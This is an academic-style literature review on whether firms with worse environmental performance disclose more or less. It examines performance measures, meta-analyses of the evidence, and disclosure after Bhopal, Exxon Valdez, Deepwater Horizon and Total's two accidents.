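Comparisons across the whole sample also partly compare products, because releases per dollar were almost seven times as high among plastics and resin makers as among soap and toiletries firms. Connors, Johnston and Gao (2013), in *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, found that investors also respond differently across industries. They rewarded electric utilities for cutting releases but did not penalise increases. They penalised chemical firms for increases but did not reward cuts, and in pulp and paper the models detected no reaction. If managers write partly for investors, the same fall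 in releases may be worth publicising in one industry and not in another.

### Rankings, ratings and fines

Researchers who want a broader measure than toxic releases can use an outside organisation's assessment. Gerde (2001) describes the most comprehensive American databases that became available in the 1990s. They were the Toxics Release Inventory and databases from KLD, the Council on Economic Priorities and the Investor Responsibility Research Center.

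The Council on Economic Priorities (CEP) was a non-profit organisation that evaluated companies' social performance. Its early environmental rankings gave researchers an assessment of firms that did not come from the firms' own publicity. The rankings covered only steel, oil, pulp and paper, and electric utilities, and they did not measure how much firms differed.

Commercial ratings cover more firms and more kinds of environmental harm. KLD marks each firm on a list of strengths, such as recycling, and a list of concerns, such as hazardous waste. Each mark is a yes or a no, so a firm that barely meets a criterion scores the same as one that far exceeds it. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) found that KLD's ratings were better at identifying bad performers than good ones, and that the strengths it listed did not accurately predict pollution or violations of the law.

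Cho, Guidry, Hageman and Patten (2012) found that firms with worse environmental performance were more likely to belong to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index and had higher reputation scores in *Newsweek*'s first ranking of green companies. This somewhat weakens one of Hummel and Schlick's checks, which treated membership of that index as a sign of good performance, although they studied European companies.

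Fines and violations reflect an official finding that a firm broke the rules. They leave out legal pollution, which may be most pollution, and they depend on where inspectors look. If inspectors visit notorious plants more often, a count of fines partly measures public exposure. A firm may also have to report its penalties, which would make the correlation between performance and disclosure more negative.

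Meng and colleagues used penalties to identify poor performers in their Chinese sample and a separate set of five criteria to identify good ones. Cho and colleagues list a correlation between performance and disclosure of −0.25 on the first measure and +0.48 on the second. The two arms of that U-shape came from different measures of performance, so part of the U-shape may come from the change in measure.

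### Ratings that reward reporting

KLD counts communication as an environmental strength and defines it partly as publishing a "substantive report". If two solvent makers have identical plants but only one publishes such a report, that firm scores higher on disclosure and also gets an extra strength from KLD. A researcher who used KLD's strengths to measure performance would then find a positive correlation between disclosure and performance, even though the two firms pollute equally.

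Dhaliwal and his co-authors used KLD scores to measure performance and a firm's first social responsibility report to measure disclosure. They found a positive correlation of only 0.09, and KLD's definition of performance may account for some of it. *The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy* also used KLD ratings but found that worse performers disclosed more. If those ratings included KLD's communication item, the study probably understated this negative relation.

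Among the 15 firms, the reporting score had a correlation of 0.64 with the number of strengths and 0.63 with the number of concerns recorded by the rating agency KLD, both statistically significant. Measuring performance by strengths would therefore suggest that good performers report better, while measuring it by concerns would suggest that bad performers do. Concerns were also much more closely related to physical pollution, with a correlation of 0.96 with total toxic releases. The correlation for strengths was 0.48, which was not significant, and its sign suggests that firms with more strengths released more.

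*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review, found the same pattern across the literature. Researchers who used positive measures of performance, such as good management practices, tended to find positive relations, while those who used negative measures, such as emissions, tended to find negative ones. Measures that combined the two gave mixed results. The review also notes that the good and bad sides of performance tend to rise together. It concludes that performance affects disclosure only so far as it reflects how visible a firm is. For example, a big, well-known chemical company would have more prizes, more spills and a longer report. This is a plausible account of the 15 firms, but when Cho and colleagues pooled the results of the studies, they could not explain the differences by the type of measure.

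### The early null studies

Early tests of the relation between disclosure and performance relied on far less data. All three used CEP's assessments, and none found a significant correlation.

Ingram and Frazier (1980) scored the annual reports of 40 firms on 20 categories of content. The correlation between performance and the total score was 0.15. Nineteen of the 20 separate correlations were positive, but none was significant, and the categories overlapped too much to count as independent evidence. Only litigation had a negative correlation (−0.14), perhaps because firms with worse records had more lawsuits to describe. Ingram and Frazier suggested that nobody outside the firms was monitoring disclosure, so poor performers could select information that made them look like good ones.

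Freedman and Jaggi (1982) tried to overcome some of the weaknesses of that study and read 10-K filings as well as annual reports. They found a correlation of −0.04 among 37 firms. Wiseman (1982) applied her index to 26 firms and found a correlation of 0.005.

These samples were too small to rule out the modest relations that later researchers found. With 40 firms, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of that size would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Ingram and Frazier's 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.17 to +0.44, a range that includes values that would support either theory. Connors and Gao's correlation among electric utilities was only 0.13, but it was significant because the sample was 324.

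Results for single industries were even less stable. Freedman and Wasley (1990) applied Wiseman's index to 50 firms, including eight oil companies. For the oil companies, the correlation was 0.77 using annual reports and −0.48 using 10-K filings. The companies may have written differently for shareholders and for the regulator, but with eight firms, one or two unusual documents could also produce this reversal.

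In 2002, Patten raised three objections to the early studies. They ignored firm size and industry, both of which affect disclosure. Their samples were confined to the few industries that CEP covered. He also doubted their performance measures. The restriction to four industries may have mattered most. All four are environmentally sensitive, and the negative relation Patten found was weaker in such industries, so it may have been harder to detect in the early samples.

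Studies using better data still reached conflicting results at first. Fekrat, Inclan and Petroni (1996) used Wiseman's index and CEP data for 26 large manufacturers in 1991. Their correlations between disclosure and performance averaged +0.34, which was not significant in such a small sample. Hughes, Anderson and Golden (2001) used an adapted index and CEP ratings for 51 firms in 1992 and 1993, and found a significant average correlation of −0.34. One difference is that Hughes and her co-authors scored the notes to the accounts and the managers' discussion of results, where a polluter is likely to have more liabilities and lawsuits to report.

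### The same index in Australia

If the disclosure index were the main source of disagreement, researchers using the same index should get similar results. The index that Clarkson and colleagues published in 2008 allows a rough test, because other researchers soon reused it. The table gives correlations from the review by Cho and colleagues, unadjusted for firm size or other characteristics. A positive number means cleaner firms disclosed more.

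| Firms | Performance measure | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 191 US firms in five polluting industries | Share of toxic waste recycled | +0.23 |
| 191 US firms in five polluting industries | Toxic releases relative to sales | +0.17 |
| 324 US electric utilities | Toxic releases relative to sales | +0.13 |
| 74 US chemical firms | Share of toxic waste recycled | Positive, not significant |
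| 74 US chemical firms | Share of toxic waste disposed of | Negative, significant for soft items |
| 92 US firms in basic materials, oil and utilities | *Newsweek* environmental impact score | −0.30 |
| 51 Australian mining and manufacturing firms | National Pollutant Inventory | Negative, significant |
| 53 Australian firms | National Pollutant Inventory | −0.15, not significant |
| 53 Australian firms | Environmental rating | +0.10, not significant |

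Clarkson, Overell and Chapple (2011) studied the 51 Australian firms, measuring performance with 2002 to 2006 data from the National Pollutant Inventory, Australia's public register of emissions. Firms with a greater tendency to pollute disclosed more, as legitimacy theorists would predict. Clarkson led both this study and the American one, so the opposite results are hard to attribute to rival researchers scoring reports differently.

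The Australian sample is also about a quarter the size of the American one and includes different industries, and Australian firms reported to a different regulator and public. Sutantoputra, Lindorff and Johnson (2012) studied 53 Australian firms in 2007 and found that disclosure correlated negatively with performance measured by the pollution register and positively with performance measured by a commercial rating. Neither correlation was significant, so their study only weakly supports the Australian result, but the change of sign fits the pattern that physical measures tend to support legitimacy theory and ratings voluntary disclosure theory.

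That pattern does not hold for the whole table. Toxic releases in the United States, a physical measure, gave positive correlations, while *Newsweek*'s impact score, a rating, gave a negative one. The choice of performance measure therefore explains some of the disagreement, and country, industry and period may explain some of the rest.

### Which controls to include

Researchers also disagree about what to hold constant. Economists who study voluntary disclosure usually control for financial characteristics such as profitability, debt and Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, because they expect a firm's financial position to affect how much it tells investors. If the polluters in a sample also needed more outside money, researchers who left out these controls might mistake a wish to attract investors for a wish to repair legitimacy.

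Guidry and Patten (2012) examined this objection in *Voluntary disclosure theory and financial control variables*. They reviewed 13 recent studies that included financial controls and found that only firm size was systematically related to environmental disclosure. They then added financial controls to Cho and Patten's 2007 study, and the negative relation between performance and disclosure remained.

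This shows that the missing controls did not produce that result. It is weaker evidence about other studies, and Patten was re-examining his own earlier work. The 13 studies might also show no pattern because they measured disclosure in different ways. Guidry and Patten called for more consistent measures.

The objection also applies to the economists' studies. Cho and colleagues point out that studies with positive results tend to include financial controls and omit variables such as media coverage. They suggest rerunning the 2008 analysis by Clarkson and colleagues with media coverage added and the financial variables removed.

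If pollution leads to disclosure by attracting attention, as legitimacy theorists think, controlling for media coverage removes much of the effect the theory predicts, so a weak remaining relation between pollution and disclosure would not count against it. Financial controls can cause a similar problem for voluntary disclosure theory if good environmental management makes firms more profitable and profitable firms disclose more. Researchers can reasonably report results both with and without the disputed controls, since the two versions answer different questions.

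## Reviews and meta-analyses

By 2016 more than 20 studies had tested the relation between environmental performance and disclosure, with conflicting results. Three teams have tried to settle the question with meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many studies into one average. One found an average close to zero, another a weak negative relation, and the third a significant positive one.

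### How to pool correlations

Two studies with opposite results show how the method works. Al-Tuwaijri and colleagues found a correlation of +0.342 among 198 firms, while Hughes and colleagues found one of −0.344 among 51.

The analyst first converts each correlation *r* into a number called Fisher's *z*:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

The conversion helps because the standard error of *r* depends on the true correlation, which nobody knows, while that of *z* depends only on the number of firms, *n*. It equals 1/√(*n* − 3). The analyst weights each study by one over the square of this error, which is *n* − 3.

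| Study | Firms | *r* | *z* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tuwaijri and colleagues | 198 | +0.342 | +0.356 | 195 |
| Hughes and co-authors | 51 | −0.344 | −0.358 | 48 |

The weighted average of *z* is (195 × 0.356 − 48 × 0.358) / 243, or about 0.21. This converts back to a correlation of 0.21, which differs significantly from zero. But the calculation uses the fixed-effect model, which assumes that both studies estimate the same true correlation and differ only by chance.

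The statistic *Q* tests that assumption. To calculate it, the analyst squares each study's distance from the average, multiplies by the study's weight and adds up the results. If the studies differed only by chance, *Q* would be about one less than the number of studies, or about 1 here, but it is 19.6. A related statistic, *I*-squared, gives the share of the variation that chance does not explain, which here is (19.6 − 1) / 19.6, or 95%.

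With so much disagreement, the analyst should switch to a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from study to study and adds an estimate of that variation to each study's own margin of error. The estimate is so large here that the difference in sample size hardly affects the weights, which become 4.0 and 3.8, and the average correlation falls to 0.01. The same two studies therefore give a clear positive relation or almost none, depending on the model.

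### Sixteen studies with an average near zero

Cho and colleagues pooled 16 studies covering 2,672 firms. Their random-effects average was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.088 to 0.114. The *p*-value was 0.796, so if the true average were exactly zero, an average at least this far from zero would turn up about 80% of the time. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, with a *Q* of 84.5, compared with about 15 expected by chance, and an *I*-squared of 82%. A less careful analysis of the same studies with fixed-effect weights would have given a statistically significant average of 0.044, which could have been taken as weak support for voluntary disclosure theory.

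Some of the studies found no relationship, but an average near zero can also come from positive and negative correlations cancelling out. The four studies that used data from the 1990s found correlations of +0.34, −0.31, −0.34 and +0.34, and their fixed-effect average was 0.001.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the period, the country, the sensitivity of the industries or the measures of disclosure and performance explained why the studies disagreed. They concluded that only the period helped explain it. Even that is doubtful, because differences between the decades accounted for only 1.0 of the 84.5 points of *Q*, no more than chance would produce. The four studies from the 1970s agreed with one another, but they covered only 153 firms in total, too few to reveal a disagreement reliably.

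They then made another check, which contradicts the first. Using a method from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, they subtracted the variance expected by chance, 0.006, from the variance they observed among the correlations, and got −0.00574. Because a variance cannot be negative, they treated it as zero and concluded that "sampling errors cause all the variations" in their results. But an *I*-squared of 82% means that sampling error explains only about 18% of the variation.

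The two claims cannot both be right, and the correlations in their table support the first. A variance of −0.00574 after the subtraction implies an observed variance of about 0.0003, which would put nearly all 16 correlations within a few hundredths of one another, but they range from −0.34 to +0.34. Recalculating from the table gives an observed variance of about 0.031, five times what chance would produce. The negative figure is probably an arithmetic error.

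The slip does not affect the average correlation of 0.013, which does not depend on that check. But the conclusion that all the studies share one true correlation, roughly zero, no longer holds. If the true correlation varies as much as the table suggests, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from about −0.36 to +0.38. That range covers nearly every result in the literature and is far wider than the confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the average.

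When Cho and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of period, the average stayed near zero throughout. They inferred that neither stricter regulation nor better reporting guidelines had brought companies' words closer to their actions. But the later studies covered different countries and used different measures than the earlier ones, so the average could easily have hidden a change in the behaviour of, say, American chemical firms.

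### A negative average and a positive one

Doan and Sassen (2020), in *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, combined 251 estimates from 62 studies, covering 56,387 observations. They found a weak negative relation between performance and disclosure, and took it as support for the view that poor performers have more reason to disclose. They also confirmed that results vary widely between studies and that the methods of measurement affect them.

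In *A meta-analytical study of cultural conditions moderating the relationship between environmental performance and disclosure*, Ali, Wilson and Saeed (2024) pooled 100 estimates from 43 studies published between 1982 and 2023. The average relationship was positive and significant. It was stronger in countries with a long-term orientation, where people put more value on future rewards. It was weaker in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, where people are less comfortable with ambiguity, and in countries with high indulgence, where people restrain their desires less.

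Culture may not explain this pattern. A country has a single score on each cultural dimension, so every study of American firms shares the American score, along with American securities law and the Toxics Release Inventory. The findings can also depend heavily on one country. *The effect of national culture on the association between profitability and social and environmental disclosure*, an earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies, found that three cultural dimensions mattered, but the pattern changed without the American studies.

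Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not deal with endogeneity, because most of the studies they pooled had not. Environmental performance and reporting may influence each other, or something else may drive both. Denby might clean up because its first report embarrassed it, and a company with a new chief executive might improve its plants and its reports in the same year. The average would be positive in either case, though neither company would be signalling its quality in the way economists describe.

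### Why the three disagree

The three teams pooled different sets of studies. Cho and colleagues left out seven studies, including Patten's from 2002, that reported neither a correlation coefficient nor a figure they could convert into one. Four of these had found a negative relation, two a positive one, and one the U-shape. When the team later added them back, assuming that each had only just reached statistical significance, the average correlation remained insignificant. For Patten's 131 firms, that assumption implies a correlation of about 0.17 in size, which may well be too small.

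Many studies also report several estimates from the same firms. These estimates are not independent evidence, and treating them as if they were gives more weight to studies that report more of them. Cho and colleagues averaged them so that each study counted once. Doan and Sassen included 251 estimates, about four per study, and Ali and colleagues included 100, about two per study.

Bewley and Li reported eight correlations, all negative, for the same 188 Canadian firms. If an analyst counted these as eight separate studies and left the other 15 studies unchanged, the fixed-effect average would move from +0.04 to −0.08 and appear highly significant, even though no new data had been collected.

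Averaging a study's results can hide disagreement among them. The Chinese study by Meng and colleagues entered the meta-analysis as a single correlation of 0.115, the mean of its negative result for poor performers and its positive result for good ones. With 533 firms, it carried a fifth of the fixed-effect weight.

A coder can also get a sign wrong. Connors and Gao measured performance by toxic releases, where higher values mean worse performance, so the sign has to be reversed before pooling. Forgetting to do this would have cut the fixed-effect average from 0.044 to 0.012. Nothing suggests this happened, but one member of the team coded all the studies, and a second coder would have been a useful safeguard.

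The choice of measures probably matters too. Doan and Sassen found that it affected results. Cho and colleagues could not explain the disagreement by the type of measure, but dividing their 16 studies into groups left very little to compare, so Doan and Sassen's finding deserves more weight. Ali and colleagues included studies published up to 2023. If recent researchers have relied more on commercial ratings, some of which reward reporting, their results would tend to be more positive, though this is a conjecture.

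Gallardo-Vázquez, Barroso-Méndez and colleagues (2019) took a broader question in *Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosure and Performance*, pooling 95 articles on social responsibility disclosure and combining financial and environmental performance. The overall relation between disclosure and performance was too small to matter in practice, but it was large enough to matter in the Americas, Asia and Oceania. The researchers also recommended total assets as the measure of company size because it produced a larger effect. That is a poor reason, since always choosing the measure with the largest effect will overstate the relation.

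### What an average can show

The pooled correlation between environmental performance and disclosure is close to zero, so heavy polluters do not consistently disclose much more or much less than clean firms. Neither theory, in its simple form, therefore describes companies in general.

The amount of disclosure alone tells an investor little about whether a firm is clean or dirty. If half of the reports from 100 clean and 100 dirty firms were long, a correlation of 0.1, near the top of the confidence interval in Cho and colleagues, would mean that 55 of the clean firms and 45 of the dirty ones published long reports. An investor guessing from report length alone would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

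An analyst often also knows how easily a firm's release figures can be checked. Suppose the correlation between environmental performance and report length is +0.3 where a register makes the figures easy to check, and −0.3 where nobody checks them. In the first setting, 65 of 100 clean firms and 35 of 100 dirty firms would publish long reports, and in the second the numbers would be reversed. An analyst who pooled the two settings equally would find no relation, even though report length would be a useful clue in both.

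The same thing can happen within a single set of firms, where the opposite patterns Hummel and Schlick found for hard and soft disclosure may cancel out in a total score. Cho and colleagues point out that a correlation would also miss a U-shape, because it measures only straight-line relations.

The heterogeneity between studies (*I*-squared of 82%) suggests that the mixture of firms, the measures or the circumstances vary from study to study. If every study scored total disclosure in the same way and contained the same mixture of firms, the results would agree, even if the effects predicted by the two theories cancelled out within each study.

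Meta-regression is one way to investigate why studies' results differ. It adds characteristics of the studies to the model (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024, *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research*). An analyst could enter the share of hard items in each disclosure index, or whether a public register existed. But if a study combines hard and soft items in one score, it contributes only one number to even a sophisticated model. Separate correlations for hard and soft items would be more useful, and many researchers could calculate them from data they already have.

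Unpublished studies are a further difficulty. Cho and colleagues used Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report different effects from large ones, and found no sign of bias (*p* = 0.494). This is only mildly reassuring, because if journals prefer significant results of either sign, the missing studies are the ones with effects near zero. Their absence would exaggerate the disagreement between studies without shifting the average.

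### Reviews since 2024

Recent meta-analyses have turned to carbon disclosure, which is what companies report about their greenhouse gas emissions, but they have mostly studied who owns and runs the company. *Firm ownership structure and voluntary carbon disclosure* (Singhania and Bhan, 2024) pools 85 estimates from 55 studies in 13 countries. *Do Board Characteristics Influence Carbon Disclosure?* (2026) covers boards of directors and suggests that future work could pool the evidence on pressure from stakeholders. That would come closer to a test of legitimacy theory. On whether firms that emit less disclose more, *Overview of research on carbon information disclosure* says the link between disclosure and environmental performance still needs investigation.

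Pham's (2025) meta-analysis of 22 studies, *Determinants of corporate social responsibility disclosure in emerging markets*, is more relevant to the dispute. It suggests that environmental exposure and regulatory pressure both affect what companies disclose. Legitimacy theory and political cost theory both predict this, so the result gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

Other reviewers summarise studies without averaging their results. Khoirunnisa and Apandi sorted 30 studies from 2019 to 2025 by theme and concluded that most companies use reporting symbolically, through selective disclosure and vague claims. Their review can identify the kinds of greenwashing researchers have described, but it only weakly supports a claim about most companies, because researchers who study greenwashing tend to pick companies where they expect to find it.

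*From transparency to transformation?* reviews 77 studies of environmental, social and governance disclosure and green innovation. The studies suggest that disclosure and innovation reinforce each other, but the evidence comes overwhelmingly from China, where the state drives much of the policy. The studies also tend to measure the quantity of disclosure and the number of patents, not environmental outcomes. A solvent maker that published a longer report and patented a new filter would count as a success in such a study even if it never installed the filter.

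## Disclosure after industrial disasters

Comparing many firms at one moment cannot easily show whether polluters write more because they are under public pressure or because they have more spills and permits to write about. A disaster at another company's plant helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a rival solvent maker's factory explodes in April and kills 30 people. Marlow and Denby have had no accidents and their releases have not changed, but residents and legislators now want to know whether their plants could explode too. If both firms write much more about the environment in their next annual reports, a change in their own pollution cannot be the reason.

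An industrial accident can threaten the legitimacy of companies far from where it happened. RWE and E.ON came under pressure in Germany after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although the accident had not made their own reactors any less safe.

The explosion also has a known date, which Denby's managers did not choose. Researchers can compare the same firm's reports before and after it, which largely removes the effects of size and industry. They still need a comparison group of firms that the disaster did not threaten, because companies may be writing more about the environment anyway. If Denby's environmental chapter grows from 12 pages to 20, and that of a paper mill of the same size grows from 12 to 15, only about five of Denby's eight extra pages are likely due to the explosion.

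### Chemical firms after Bhopal

The gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant killed about 4,000 people and injured about 200,000. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that other chemical companies' share prices fell significantly after the leak, but fell less for companies that had already published more about the environment in their financial reports. Blacconiere and Patten inferred that investors took such disclosure as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulation.

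Share prices can show whether disclosure is worth anything to a firm in a crisis, but not why the firm disclosed. The evidence from Bhopal is also weaker than it may seem. Blacconiere and Patten found a protective effect of disclosure when they measured firm size by revenues, but the effect disappeared when they used the logarithm of revenues, which keeps a few very large firms from dominating the comparison. The losses may not have lasted. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, found that the spillover to other chemical producers was significant but economically small, and that later gains completely offset it.

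Investors were right to expect regulation. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory and amended Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* provides some evidence that the share prices of chemical firms with fuller disclosure in their 10-K filings reacted less negatively to the amendments. The reaction was more negative for firms with larger Superfund costs, as measured from EPA data. This adds to the Bhopal evidence because the measure of exposure comes from the government, so a firm could not improve it by disclosing more.

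Patten and Trompeter studied the chemical firms' accounts for the year of the leak and found that firms with more extensive earlier disclosure had less incentive to make accounting adjustments that lowered their reported profits. The political cost hypothesis explains this result. A firm that expects trouble from legislators can try to look less prosperous or more responsible, so a firm that already looks responsible because of its disclosures has less need to report lower profits.

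### The other oil companies after Exxon Valdez

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska on 24 March 1989. Patten (1992), in *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill*, found that other oil companies' reports scored higher on a seven-item index of environmental disclosure after the spill, as legitimacy theorists would expect.

He did not analyse the seven items separately, so the result does not show whether companies added promises or liabilities. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because some people were already calling the 1990s "the decade of the environment" and companies in other industries may have been writing more about it too.

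Exxon also needed to repair its legitimacy, and it explained its motive unusually plainly. Its *Shareholders' Environmental Report* (1990) survives as an internal draft, which the public affairs department sent to lawyers, consultants and executives for comment on 31 October 1990, before printing. The chairman, L. G. Rawl, wrote in his opening message that Exxon had "a special obligation to report on our environmental record". He said that the Valdez accident had overshadowed Exxon's achievements and led the public to doubt whether it was a good steward of the environment, and that the report was partly a response to that concern.

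The draft that follows contains both hard and soft disclosure. Exxon reports that it halved emissions from its refineries between 1973 and 1989, and that its chemical business aims to cut emissions by another 50% within five years. It also praises the "unswerving commitment" of its management. It lists changes made since the accident, including a new corporate department for environment and safety and a marine scientist on the board. A few pages later, the draft says that royalties from Exxon's oil wells help to fund wildlife refuges in Louisiana, which have the densest population of wild alligators in North America. The changes since the accident fit Lindblom's strategy of changing conduct and telling the public about it, while the passage on wildlife refuges fits the strategy of diverting attention to another subject.

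Exxon included some of the bad news. The draft covers a refinery explosion that killed two people in December 1989 and a leak of some 500,000 gallons of heating oil near New York the next month. But it adds that the leaking pipeline had passed a test a month earlier and that an outside force had split it. Most of the figures for improvement start in the 1970s, so a reader can learn very little from them about whether Exxon became more careful after the accident.

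Exxon's report is evidence only about motive. The company had caused the spill, so unlike its competitors, it had much more to report.

### Rising shares and a rising threat

Patten and Nance (1998), in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, followed the shares of 25 oil companies other than Exxon for 15 trading days after the Exxon Valdez spill and found significant gains, after allowing for market movements. Petrol prices had jumped after the accident, and investors seem to have welcomed the extra income.

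The gains were smaller for large firms, for firms that discussed Alaskan operations in their financial reports and for firms that had previously disclosed less about the environment. Patten and Nance concluded that the threat of regulation lowered share values, but that higher petrol prices more than made up for it.

This result makes it harder to argue that oil companies disclosed more to calm frightened shareholders, since the average shareholder had just made money. But shareholders could be pleased about prices and also worried about the spill in Alaska. A company whose shares have risen by 5% may still want to reassure investors who think they should have risen by 8%.

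An oil spill can threaten oil companies' legitimacy without threatening their share prices. Motorists who are paying more for petrol because of a spill are unlikely to think better of oil companies. If managers write mainly for the public, they have reason to disclose more even when their shares are rising.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. BP had leased the rig and was held largely responsible for the clean-up. The disaster offers a cleaner test than Valdez because it had no discernible effect on oil and gas prices and some oil companies were much more exposed than others. The government halted new deepwater drilling permits for six months and suspended work on 33 exploratory wells in the Gulf, which posed little threat to companies drilling in Texas.

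Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, used this difference to study share prices and disclosure. The figures below come from an earlier working paper version, which covered 162 oil and gas firms other than BP, 29 of them with deepwater operations in US waters. Over the first eight trading days after the explosion, shares in those 29 firms fell about 5.7% relative to the returns predicted from the stock market and the oil price. This was more extreme than the result in any of the 39 ordinary eight-day periods used for comparison. The industry as a whole showed no reliable loss.

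They then scored each firm's last 10-K filing before the spill from 0 to 7, giving one point for each type of environmental information it contained, such as a disaster plan, the amount spent on environmental protection or a lawsuit over pollution. Offshore firms with scores above the median lost about 1.5%, and the other offshore firms lost about 8.2%.

The gap is large, but it is based on 29 firms. It remains statistically significant under most measures of company size, but usually not when size is measured as the logarithm of total assets. By the end of July, the offshore firms' average loss was under 1% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

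Heflin and Wallace interpret the gap as voluntary disclosure theorists would, arguing that investors believed firms with fuller disclosure were better prepared for new rules and less likely to have a similar accident. But they acknowledge that polluters' shares would also fall less if polluters disclosed more to look responsible and investors believed them. A smaller loss therefore shows that investors found the disclosure reassuring, but not that they were right to trust it.

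#### What the firms wrote next

Heflin and Wallace also compared companies' 10-K filings from before and after the spill. Companies said more about their plans for dealing with disasters, but did not change what they said about environmental spending, liabilities, lawsuits or regulation.

For disaster plans, the researchers gave one point to a firm that mentioned laws requiring such a plan, two to a firm that mentioned its own plan and three to a firm that described its plan in detail. Here are the average increases, with the figures for the other firms worked out from the totals:

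| | 27 firms drilling in US waters | 130 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that mentioned the spill | 85% | 15% |
| Increase in the share mentioning a disaster plan or the laws that require one | 22 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Average increase in detail (0 to 3 scale) | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Heflin and Wallace report that firms with and without offshore operations increased this kind of disclosure, but the offshore firms, about a sixth of the sample, account for roughly three quarters of the increase in detail. The other 130 firms are a comparison group, like the paper mill in the example above. Their disclosure increased only slightly, so a general trend toward disclosing disaster plans cannot explain much of the increase among the offshore firms.

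The published version adds that firms with poorer environmental records before the spill were more likely to add information about disaster plans. This appears to strongly support legitimacy theory, since the threat was new and the poor performers responded by disclosing more. Heflin and Wallace nevertheless conclude that the evidence as a whole best fits voluntary disclosure theory. They point out that the poor performers' records improved after the spill, so the extra disclosure was "not entirely window dressing".

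The improvement supports their conclusion less than they suggest. A firm that changes its conduct and tells people about it is following the first of Lindblom's strategies for repairing legitimacy. It would count against legitimacy theory if poor performers had kept quiet, but their disclosing more and then improving is consistent with the theory.

Verrecchia's model gives voluntary disclosure theorists a better argument. Suppose that firms were worth anything from 100 to 200 before a disaster, and that disclosure costs 10. A firm then stays silent if its value is less than 120, so a fifth of firms say nothing. After the disaster, preparedness matters far more, and an unprepared firm might be worth nothing. If values now range from 0 to 200, the threshold is 20, and only a tenth of firms stay silent. The best firms were already disclosing, so the new disclosure comes from firms between the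 bottom tenth and the bottom fifth. The model would therefore also predict an increase in disclosure among poor performers.

The two theories still disagree about the least prepared firms. In Verrecchia's model, these firms stay silent even after the disaster because they gain nothing by revealing how unprepared they are, whereas legitimacy theorists expect them to disclose the most. With only 27 offshore firms, the bottom tenth would contain two or three, too few to show which theory is right.

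### Total's two accidents

Cho's dissertation instead followed one company, the French oil company Total, through two accidents. In December 1999 the Erika, an ageing tanker chartered by Total, broke up off Brittany and spilled almost 20,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. In September 2001 an explosion at AZF, a Total-owned chemical plant in Toulouse, killed 31 people and injured nearly 2,500.

Cho sorted the environmental statements in Total's annual reports by the purpose they seemed to serve:

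| Year of report | Improving the company's image in general | Improving its image on a specific event | Avoiding the subject or denying responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 2000 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 2001 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 34 |
| 2002 | 27 | 4 | 2 | 33 |

Before the Erika sank, the annual messages from Total's chairman had not discussed environmental concerns. The 1999 message mentioned the accident without naming the ship. Total's general level of environmental disclosure jumped in 1999, fell a little in 2000 and rose again in 2001 to a higher level than before. Cho notes that this pattern fits earlier studies, including one of Australian companies that an environmental regulator had successfully prosecuted.

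A member of Total's sustainable development team told Cho in an interview that the company's communication in the first week after the Erika accident was a complete failure, because it kept strictly to the company's legal position and expressed no compassion. The same person said that Total sometimes stays silent to avoid feeding a controversy. If a company says little in the first days on its lawyers' advice and more later because of public anger, a researcher who looks only at annual reports will see only the later response.

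After the Toulouse explosion, Total suggested a link with the terrorist attacks in the United States ten days earlier. According to Cho, it did so in interviews with journalists but not in its press releases or other official documents. Companies seem to be more careful about what they put in writing, which is a reason to take annual reports a little more seriously than interviews.

Total had caused or at least been involved in both accidents, so it had more to report each time. It also bought the oil companies PetroFina and Elf Aquitaine around the time of the Erika accident, and a bigger company would probably have written a longer environmental section in 1999 even without the accident. Cho conducted the interviews in 2006, when everyone knew how badly the affair had gone.

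### Public acceptance, investors or the law

More disclosure after a disaster fits legitimacy theory, but investors may also want to know whether their own company could suffer a similar accident. A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, shareholders at ExxonMobil's annual meeting demanded more information on the risks of its oil sands projects, which have nothing to do with deepwater drilling. New laws may also require companies to report more. The size of the increase cannot distinguish these explanations, but the content of the new material might:

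| Why the firm writes more | What it should add | Which firms should add it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| To keep public acceptance | Commitments, awards and reassurance | Firms the public links with the accident, until attention fades |
| To answer investors | Likely costs, insurance and safety measures, including bad news | Firms with similar operations, for as long as the risk lasts |
| To obey a new law | The items the law names | Every firm the law covers, from the date it takes effect |

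Total's reports fit the first row best. Most of its statements concerned its general record, and the number fell from 24 to 15 the year after the Erika sank, although the risks of shipping oil remained. The chairman's messages are a slight exception, since they covered the environment more in 2000 than in 1999.

The filings after Deepwater Horizon fit the second row better. PetroQuest Energy warned of higher insurance costs and drilling delays, and Murphy Oil expected more regulation and more expensive operations. A company that wanted only to improve its image would have no reason to volunteer such warnings. In the working paper, firms with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, also added more about their disaster plans, while firms whose institutional shares were concentrated among a few holders added less. Heflin and Wallace think large holders have less need of public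 filings because they can ask managers privately. These results depended on how they set up the analysis, and they cautioned that the sample was small.

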